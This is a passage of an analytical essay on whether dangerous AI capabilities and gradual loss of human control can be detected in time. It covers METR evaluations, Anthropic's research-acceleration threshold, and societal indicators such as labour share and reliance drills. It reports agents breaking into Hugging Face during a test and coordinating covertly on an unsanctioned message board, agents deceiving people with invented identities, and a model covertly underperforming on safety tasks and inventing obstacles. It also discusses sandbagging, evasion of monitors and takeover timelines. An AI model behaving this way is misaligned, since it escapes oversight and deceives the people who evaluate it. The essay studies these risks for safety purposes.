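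Outside reviewers came to a similar view of which parts of the case were strong. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would have revealed a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

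## Whether dangerous capabilities are detected in time

Testers can watch for the right capability and still find it too late. Whether the lead time is long enough depends on several delays. Count from the day a model first has the capability. Let w be the wait until the next test, a the time testers need to run the test and make sense of the result, r the time people need to respond, and L the time the capability takes to become irreversibly harmful. Monitoring protects people only if

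w + a + r < L.

A company can detect and respond to a dangerous capability sooner by testing more often or preparing safeguards in advance. Nobody knows how soon a capability will be used after it appears, and the delay probably varies a lot between capabilities. A model that can coach a novice through making a virus does no harm until a novice who wants to make one uses it. A model that can automate AI research may start doing so the same day, because its developer built it partly for that purpose.

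### How much changes between tests

METR measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. Over t months the horizon therefore grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6), and a laboratory that tests every six months misses a rise of

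2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

between one test and the next. The best public models of November 2026 could handle 27-hour tasks. At that rate, their successors would handle 86-hour tasks, about two working weeks, by the next test.

Models also keep improving while people analyse the result and respond. Suppose tests run every six months and a capability appears just after one of them. If testers take a month to interpret the next result and the company takes three more months to build safeguards, the total delay is ten months. The table shows how much the horizon grows over different delays. The seven-month column roughly matches the pace from 2019 to 2025.

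| Total delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 10 months | 2.7 times | 6.9 times |

A company that set its warning threshold at a third of the dangerous level and needed ten months to react would have been safe at the older pace. At the newer pace, it would react far too late with the same procedures.

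A time horizon is not itself a dangerous capability, and developers usually test when they have a new model rather than at fixed intervals. But the arithmetic applies to any skill that improves at a similar rate, and to anything a company does on a schedule, such as Anthropic's regular risk reports.

Uncertainty in the measurements can delay detection by more than the gap between tests does. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval was so wide because the model passed so many of the tasks that few were left to show how capable it was. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress. If the danger threshold had been 24 hours, testers couldn't have told whether the model was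 eight months short of it or five months past it.

Cotra guessed in January that the best models would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this guess was much too conservative. In November the figure for public models reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. That is close to her original guess, though results from the two sets aren't directly comparable.

### A year of faster AI research

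Automated AI research is the capability that Karnofsky and others most want to detect early, because it could produce the other dangerous capabilities. It has also been the most difficult case for monitors so far.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report, partly from a survey of its staff, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the survey weak evidence because it had too few respondents and too few answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research a great deal *before* it could do all of it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. METR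 could give that second reason only because three months had passed without such a report, and it asked Anthropic for evidence that would change sooner.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, participants discuss an Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median twofold speed-up. One participant didn't believe the figure because an earlier METR experiment had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

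Tests of research tasks would normally have provided the earlier evidence, but Anthropic's best tests for automated research had saturated by the time of its August report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). When a model passes every available test, the tests can't show whether its ability is slightly or far beyond what the hardest question requires. Evaluators therefore had to rely more on indirect signs, such as how much code researchers produced and how quickly the company's models improved.

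Those signs can differ without either being wrong. In July, METR (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers by more than a factor of two, with a range of 2.33 to 2.66 under one set of assumptions about code. Anthropic had estimated that the speedup to its research as a whole was well below a factor of two. METR considered the two estimates compatible and listed reasons its own might be too high. For example, AI might write longer code for the same job, or researchers might be producing code they would never have bothered to write by hand.

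Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a calculation that helps explain the gap. AI improves through more computing power and through better algorithms. In a simplified version, each contributes half the normal rate of progress, and finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. If AI doubles the researchers' pace and nothing else changes, overall progress speeds up by a factor of only

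0.5 + 0.5 × √2 ≈ 1.2.

A change that small is easy to miss in noisy data. For overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and labour would have to speed up by a factor of 3² = 9. Cotra's own range is four to nine, which she raises to about ten because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about twelve. The model is crude, and she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. But if the model is even roughly right, researchers' work changes greatly before overall progress doubles, so a doubling is a late signal.

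In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from the same data, which is 0.03 below the doubling that Anthropic had set as its threshold for automated research.

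METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zinner points out that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

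METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR estimated that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

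The estimate depends on how the analysis is done. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of treating the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR had further evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders couldn't check whether 1.4 or 1.9 was closer to the truth.

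Anthropic changed what it said about its own monitoring over the same few weeks. In its share prospectus of 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. Zinner found that the company added a week later that this had already happened. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, based on what it expected rather than what it had observed.

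On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him calling six weeks "substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also disclosed two earlier delays. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

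### Did the monitoring work?

Monitoring arguably worked in time. A company let outsiders examine its most sensitive data, and they found that progress had sped up. The company then declared a threshold met and slowed down before any catastrophe. The rule that expectations count was important because benchmark results describe research that has already taken place, so a company that waits for them will always act on old information.

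The declaration may have come late. METR places the start of the faster period in October 2025, more than a year earlier. If the models of 15 July 2026 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic took almost four months to declare it and four and a half months to announce the training delay. At the November rate, time horizons grow about 2.4-fold in four and a half months.

It is also hard to credit the tests with the conclusion, because most of them had saturated. The conclusion came from a company-wide rate of progress and from forecasts that remain private. It is also unclear whether the threshold led to the delay. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. Pressure from critics may also have contributed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than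 100 people protested outside the company's offices on the day its shares began trading, and that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with it.

Delaying the next model doesn't stop existing ones from helping with research, so Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help build its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. Two weeks is enough for a preliminary assessment like the one METR (2026) made of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. METR had access to the model for ten working days. It ran a small number of its own tests but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. The investigation that revealed the acceleration took 78 days, so it would fit within a 90-day waiting period but not a 14-day one.

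Whether any of this was early enough depends on how soon AIs could take over. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks this could happen within six to twelve months, and that he has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If the shorter figure is right, another four and a half months between a crossing and a response would use up three quarters of the time left. Many people reject forecasts like his, and a company with several years left could take that long and still respond in time.

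### An early alarm in biology and a late one in hacking

Anthropic acted sooner in biology. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model could help a novice make such a weapon, as it had been able to do for every earlier model, though it hadn't found that Opus 4 could give such help.

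Under a rule like that, the alarm goes off when tests can no longer show that a model is safe, which may be well before the danger is real. The alarm probably was early in this case, since models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to novices' work in the laboratory. Anthropic could act early because filters cost far less than a pause and it could keep selling the model. An alarm about automated research calls for slower development, which is expensive, so a company has more reason to wait until it is sure the danger is real.

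The early alarm didn't ensure a sound response. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers, the detection software in its filters. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, as ai.rud.is reports, and raised its estimate of the past risk. If a company switches on a safeguard that isn't working, r in the inequality continues until someone finds and repairs the fault.

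Testers can look for the right capability and still find it too late to prevent harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skill, so the test gave no advance warning. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

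Nobody could have learned from one agent's hacking score that hundreds of agents would cooperate, or that the environment had a way out. There may have been an earlier sign. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks, at one point under a name almost identical to an administrator's. OpenAI announced this only in September, though it seems to have known for many months. When a company keeps a warning to itself, nobody else gains time to prepare. Moody also describes agents in a hacking test at Britain's AI Security Institute that invented human identities and used them to trick people, a different skill from the one being tested.

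In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, applying the standard that Anthropic had applied to biology fifteen months earlier, but it did so only after an attack on another company. OpenAI could learn from the July incident because the damage was limited and repairable, but developers would not have that chance with a capability whose first use caused irreversible damage.

### Scores that are too low

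All of these dates depend on tests showing what a model can do. A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In March, METR (2026) warned in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that this could weaken the company's assessment of the model's alignment. In a capability test, such a model might deliberately do badly.

OpenAI found something close to this in November 2026 and reported it in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented them as safety research and about 16% when it presented them as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was underperforming. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about some of the work, such as teaching other models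 to evade monitors.

This is limited evidence of concealment, because the model did worse at safety work, whereas an AI hiding a dangerous skill would do worse on tests of that skill. Nothing suggests that Astra had a plan. A uniform shortfall of this size would also affect monitoring fairly little. If a measured time horizon were ten sixteenths of its true value, it would be about two and a half months out of date, compared with the 13 months covered by METR's interval for Opus 4.6.

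More seriously, OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap, so finding that model's scores accurate would have revealed little about its successor. The gap also grew during training, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. A model that held back only near a threshold it knew about could distort a test's results much more than one that was a third worse at everything.

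Evaluators have some ways to check whether a model is strategically underperforming. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI read the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained and monitored the model added to METR's confidence. Checking the reasoning works only if people or other AIs can read it and it reflects what the model is doing, and METR expected that extending this method to more capable models would take considerable work.

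### Smooth progress and sudden results

Barak argued for capability testing on the grounds that abilities grow continuously, so testers can measure them at many points. Others reply that what a model can do in practice can still change abruptly while its benchmark scores improve smoothly. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose an attack has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the chance of a mistake is the same at every step.

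| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 78% |

In this model, halving the error rate doubles the time horizon, so each row comes about 3.6 months after the one above it. A laboratory that tested the whole attack every six months might see it succeed 13% of the time in one test and 53% in the next. In earlier tests, the attack would almost always have failed.

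Meanwhile, the error rate falls steadily. Testers who recorded performance on individual steps could have predicted the jump, so scoring only complete successes makes it look more sudden. They would still need to know how many steps a real attack takes and how often an AI can recover from a mistake, and nobody can measure either for a takeover. Recovery matters because an AI that notices and corrects its errors reaches the steep part of the curve sooner.

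Progress may also look smooth to one observer and sudden to another. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results over the year (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Someone with data only on public models could argue that progress had jumped once, at the first Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. Once METR added the unreleased models, the data showed a general acceleration. The people who would have to pass laws or prepare defences were outside the company, so they saw a jump.

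Even people who follow AI progress closely can misjudge its pace. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of an earlier acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In both cases, extending the previous trend would have underestimated the pace of progress.

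A model's practical ability can also jump without any change to the model itself. Better supporting software greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's hacking, and the agents in July gained from a message board. Regular tests of models would miss both gains unless testers repeated the tests whenever the tools or the number of copies changed.

The reply to Barak is right about outcomes, but something measurable usually does change first, as he argues. How much this helps a monitor depends on access to internal data and on measuring the components of a dangerous task well before a model can complete it.

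### When models are no longer too weak

Jurkovic and colleagues judged the misalignment risk low in October 2026, mainly on the inability argument, which holds that models aren't capable enough to cause the harm. That argument weakens as the length of the tasks models can complete doubles. Anthropic had already raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in its previous report to "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is.

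Neither safeguards nor alignment training is ready to replace that argument. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A developer in this position needs to improve its controls before the argument fails, so r becomes the time needed to develop methods that don't yet exist. Nobody has a good estimate of that time.

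Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Nolan reports that it is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. That should shorten r somewhat. Extra staff can test filters and read logs within weeks, but more people may not speed up the search for a reliable way to identify a model's goals.

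Each judgement of low risk covers only the models that existed when the evaluators made it. Jurkovic and colleagues published their judgement on 20 October, about a report whose coverage ended in July. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 between those dates and Mythos 5.2 three weeks after the judgement came out.

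## Whether gradual loss of control gives measurable warning

METR and Anthropic disagreed about how much AI was speeding up research, but they knew which company to examine. Gradual disempowerment can't be detected by examining one company, and the only capability it requires is competence at ordinary jobs, which AI companies openly advertise. Anyone who wanted a warning would have to measure, across society, who earns the income, who makes the decisions, and whether people could still manage without AI.

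Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking labour's share of income, AI's share of GDP and the proportion of corporate decisions made mostly by AI. They didn't specify what levels would be dangerous. Their comparison with oil states implies another indicator, the share of a government's revenue that comes from taxes on wages, though they don't list it as something to measure. Other writers have suggested also tracking people's ability to notice AI's mistakes. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, collects measures of this kind for the economy, culture and the state.

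### Income and taxes

Government statisticians already measure labour's share of income, the part of a country's output that goes to pay and benefits. In the United States it fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It had stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, as Reuters reports in *Fed's Barr* (2026). A different measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

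The decline began long before AI could do much office work, although it resembles the early stage of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. GDN Online attributes it to weaker unions, the move of factory jobs overseas, automation and "potentially" AI. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers, though he saw signs that it was replacing younger and less experienced ones in some sectors. The falling share also doesn't mean that pay is falling, because profits have grown faster than pay.

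The pace is slow, too. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts the share in the third quarter 1.6% below its level a year earlier, which is less than one percentage point. In the invented economy used earlier to illustrate disempowerment, automation cut labour's share from 60% to 10%. At 1.6% a year, the American share would take about a century to get there:

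52.8 × 0.984¹⁰³ ≈ 10.

A monitor would therefore watch for the falls to accelerate. The year-on-year falls over the last five quarters were 1.2%, 0.7%, 1.4%, 1.8% and 1.6%, which might be the start of an acceleration or noise.

Finance ministries could calculate the wage-tax indicator from accounts they already keep. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in roughly half of tax revenue, although some of that is tax on investment income. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also compares a state funded by AI taxes with one funded by oil, and gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of countries where most people live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly prosperous and are better examples of countries whose citizens can't vote out the government.

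As a remedy, the paper proposes that legislators pass a token tax (a tax on the use of AI) early, while governments still need their citizens. But the tax would itself raise the indicator, the share of government revenue that comes from AI. The same share could therefore mean either that a government was providing for people who had lost their jobs or that it no longer needed them.

### Decisions handed to AI

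AI companies have the best data on delegation because they can see how people use their models. In a sample from one week of February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that collaborative use, in which Claude works alongside a person, had risen slightly since its previous report, both in its chat app and when other companies' software called the model. So delegation, measured this way, doesn't always increase as models improve.

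Anthropic (2026) added a survey of users in April. Roughly half of about 9,700 respondents thought AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks, according to Enterprise DNA's summary (2026), and 35% expected it to handle most or nearly all of their work within a year. Claude users are not typical workers, though, and people may not have handed over all the tasks that AI can handle.

Task counts also don't measure how much each task matters. A manager who has AI write fifty memos but makes every decision may give up less control than one who asks it once a month whom to dismiss. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) therefore looks at who chooses the research questions and experiments, and who gives the go-ahead. It proposes that AI companies publish a list of decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run or shutting down agents, and report any cases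 in which agents got around those limits.

Reserving a decision for a person does little if that person approves whatever the AI suggests. Under the same proposal, companies would plant flawed suggestions among the real ones and publish the share that staff override. This could work well for routine approvals, but the most important decisions are rare, which limits how many tests a company can run. If a company planted three bad suggestions in a year, staff who approve half of all bad suggestions would still have about a 13% chance (0.5³) of catching all three.

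There is already some evidence that reviewers tire. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examined how software practitioners supervise AI agents. In its survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of information, and about a quarter felt that their attention was limited or had declined. Attention can also recover, as it did for one interviewee who became more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents. Throughout such changes, an organisation's records might show that a human approved every action but not how closely anyone had looked.

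### Working without AI

Bengio and colleagues cite two studies of how relying on AI affects people. In one, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). They compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

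The fall was 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Patients weren't assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed, and the doctors' workload may have changed. The study also doesn't show whether the skill would return with practice. But it is a rare direct measurement of what people can do once the AI is gone, and it was possible only because the centres had recorded their doctors' performance beforehand.

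*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions, apparently because disagreeing with the AI meant extra work. People with favourable attitudes to AI also caught fewer errors than sceptics, although the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random. A workplace that wants its staff to catch mistakes should therefore make it easy to object.

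*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of decades of research on automation, warns of a feedback loop. If a tired supervisor approves poor work and the developer then trains the model on that approval, the next version will produce more poor work. The supervisor's record of approvals would look like it kept improving as the loop repeated.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing how well people check AI advice by deliberately giving them faulty advice and seeing whether they notice. A hospital might add a wrong diagnosis to a doctor's queue, with safeguards to keep it from reaching a patient. The drill is meant to detect over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as trusting AI advice when one would have decided better alone.

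By that definition, over-reliance can shrink while dependence grows. Once an AI reads scans better than any doctor at a hospital, a doctor who always accepts its advice isn't over-relying on it, even if the hospital couldn't cope without it. To find out how it would cope, the hospital would need a separate test with the AI switched off.

### From one user to a whole society

The largest study of disempowerment so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is about individuals. The researchers used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. In the paper, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.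 Transcripts seldom show what users believed or did afterwards, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's *potential* to have these effects.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, the potential to seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In one pattern, users asked Claude for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and apparently sent what it wrote. Some users later regretted sending AI-drafted messages.

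Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who was sending feedback could explain the rise. Users also gave conversations with such potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that judged its product by customer satisfaction could see its score improve as the problem grew.

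A low rate in this study is little reassurance about a society's gradual disempowerment, because every conversation could be harmless while people lost their place in the economy. Sharma and colleagues point out that people can see the world accurately and act on their own values, and still live in circumstances that don't suit them. A civil servant who loses her job to an AI, and understands exactly why, isn't situationally disempowered in the study's sense. Someone whose chatbot writes his love letters still has his job and his vote.

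Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two might connect. Before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, competition will still favour their work. The study didn't test this, which would be hard to do with chat transcripts because the effect depends on which companies win.

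Losing a skill can also affect a person and a society differently. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS and is no worse off. For society, it matters whether enough people somewhere keep the skill. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in celestial navigation in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy might disrupt GPS. It could do so easily because some people still knew how to teach it.

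### Warnings without a danger level

A capability threshold is based on a particular harm. When testers check whether a model can coach a novice through making a virus, they know which harm they are worried about and roughly how capable the model must be to cause it. For gradual loss of control, nobody has worked out what labour share, or what proportion of delegated decisions, would leave people unable to recover control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists finding such tipping points among the research still to do, along with distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

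The second task is at least as hard, because most of these indicators also rise when AI is helping people. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, gives the example of a world in which everyone uses AI to write all their code, which many people would call a success. The post also warns against equating power with the number of options a person has. For example, someone wouldn't gain much if an AI gave them a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons.

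One reply is to follow trends and do without a fixed danger level. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* fears that armed forces could lose control in steps too small to notice until they had already given up authority, and it suggests long-term studies that might catch the drift. Trends tell more when someone reads several of them together. Imagine an agency in which AI drafts 10,000 decisions a year, 2% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. They miss

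10,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 20.

If the agency doubles its use of AI and reviewers still catch 90%, they miss 40 errors while getting twice as much done, which may be a good bargain. If their attention slips so that they catch only 60%, they miss

20,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 160.

The agency's use of AI has doubled in both cases. In the second case, eight times as many errors are getting through as before, but only the drill results show this.

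Trend monitoring has to begin early, because if nobody measured a skill before AI arrived, later measurements have no baseline. Trends can also mislead. Jedlička expects people's resistance to interrupt any smooth decline, and if it does, a few good years might reflect a strike or a new law rather than a lasting recovery.

### Testing whether people could go back

People depend on electricity and still govern themselves, so dependence alone isn't a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost any realistic way to restore it. That makes how hard a delegation is to reverse the most relevant of these indicators. It is also the hardest to observe, because a service that people could easily take back looks the same from day to day as one they couldn't.

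Suppose a benefits office gives its casework to an AI and keeps 100 trained caseworkers on other duties. Each year, 10% of those who could still do the old job leave or forget how. After t years, the number left is

100 × 0.9ᵗ.

If the office needs 40 people to run a basic service by hand, it loses that ability in the ninth year, when the number falls from 43 to 39. Nothing about the AI changes that year. Claims still go out on time, and managers discover the loss only if the system fails or someone tries to replace it. If new caseworkers take two years to train, the office needs the warning by the seventh year.

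The office could get that warning by switching the AI off in one branch for a week every year and recording the delays, mistakes and extra cost of working by hand. Hospitals already rehearse for computer failures in a similar way. A week-long test may understate how much the office depends on the AI, because difficult cases can wait until it comes back and the branch can borrow experienced people from other branches. That help wouldn't be available if every branch lost the AI at once. Tests on live services can also hurt the people who depend on them, so a hospital would have to start with low-risk work.

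Such a test measures practical ability but not the will to use it, which people also need. In one version of Critch's production web, governments can't close the automated companies because the people who rely on them would fight to keep them open. An office drill would not reveal this opposition. A commenter on the forum post argues that drills with planted errors concentrate on mistakes that are easy to foresee and ignore an institution's incentives. A doctor might spot every planted error and still keep quiet about a real one that could get the hospital sued.

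### Who would have to act

An AI company that finds a dangerous capability in a model can delay the model's release. But the data that would indicate gradual disempowerment is often held by organisations that can't do much about it, and may not be available to those that could.

| Indicator | Who could measure it | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Statistics offices | Governments, through taxes and benefits |
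| Reliance on wage taxes | Finance ministries | Legislatures |
| Decisions handed to AI | Employers and, in part, AI companies | Employers and their regulators |
| Skill without AI | Hospitals, firms and professional bodies | The same organisations, through training |
| Cost of reversal | Whoever runs the service | The same, with governments for essential services |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly concludes that much of the risk management has to happen downstream of AI companies, because the companies could remove the risk at its source only by withholding the general competence that makes AI useful, and few people want that. The paper follows only one illustrative path and assigns no probabilities, so it can't settle how to divide the work. It also observes that risk management is less mature downstream than at the leading developers.

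Its historical comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when a large sell order and high-speed trading programs briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off American shares. The collapse took minutes, but the shift to automated trading behind it had taken years. Regulators responded by having exchanges pause trading in any share whose price moved too far too fast. This downstream fix worked without anyone having to find a fault in each trading program. Labour markets and ministries lack the advantages that made this case easy: prices had mostly recovered within the hour, a single regulator had authority over the exchanges, and everyone could agree on what a crash looked like.

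The argument for downstream management can also excuse developers from too much responsibility. Anthropic's usage reports show that a developer can see changes in delegation across thousands of workplaces, while each employer sees only its own. Developers also decide how easily a user can reject a suggestion, which affected how many errors people accepted in Beck and colleagues' experiment. They decide, too, whether to train on approval from users who may have stopped checking. They can't repair a country's tax system, but they could share what they see with the people responsible for it. Anthropic has begun to adopt usage thresholds that look for heavy reliance where a model might commit sabotage, so a ministry that relied just as heavily on a perfectly obedient model would not meet them.

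Governments would have to do most of the remaining monitoring, and they have a conflict of interest. A finance ministry would be best placed to see a shift away from wage taxes but, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, would have the least reason to warn the public. An independent statistics office could publish the figures on a fixed schedule, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does for labour's share, but voters would have to act on them while their votes could still influence the government.
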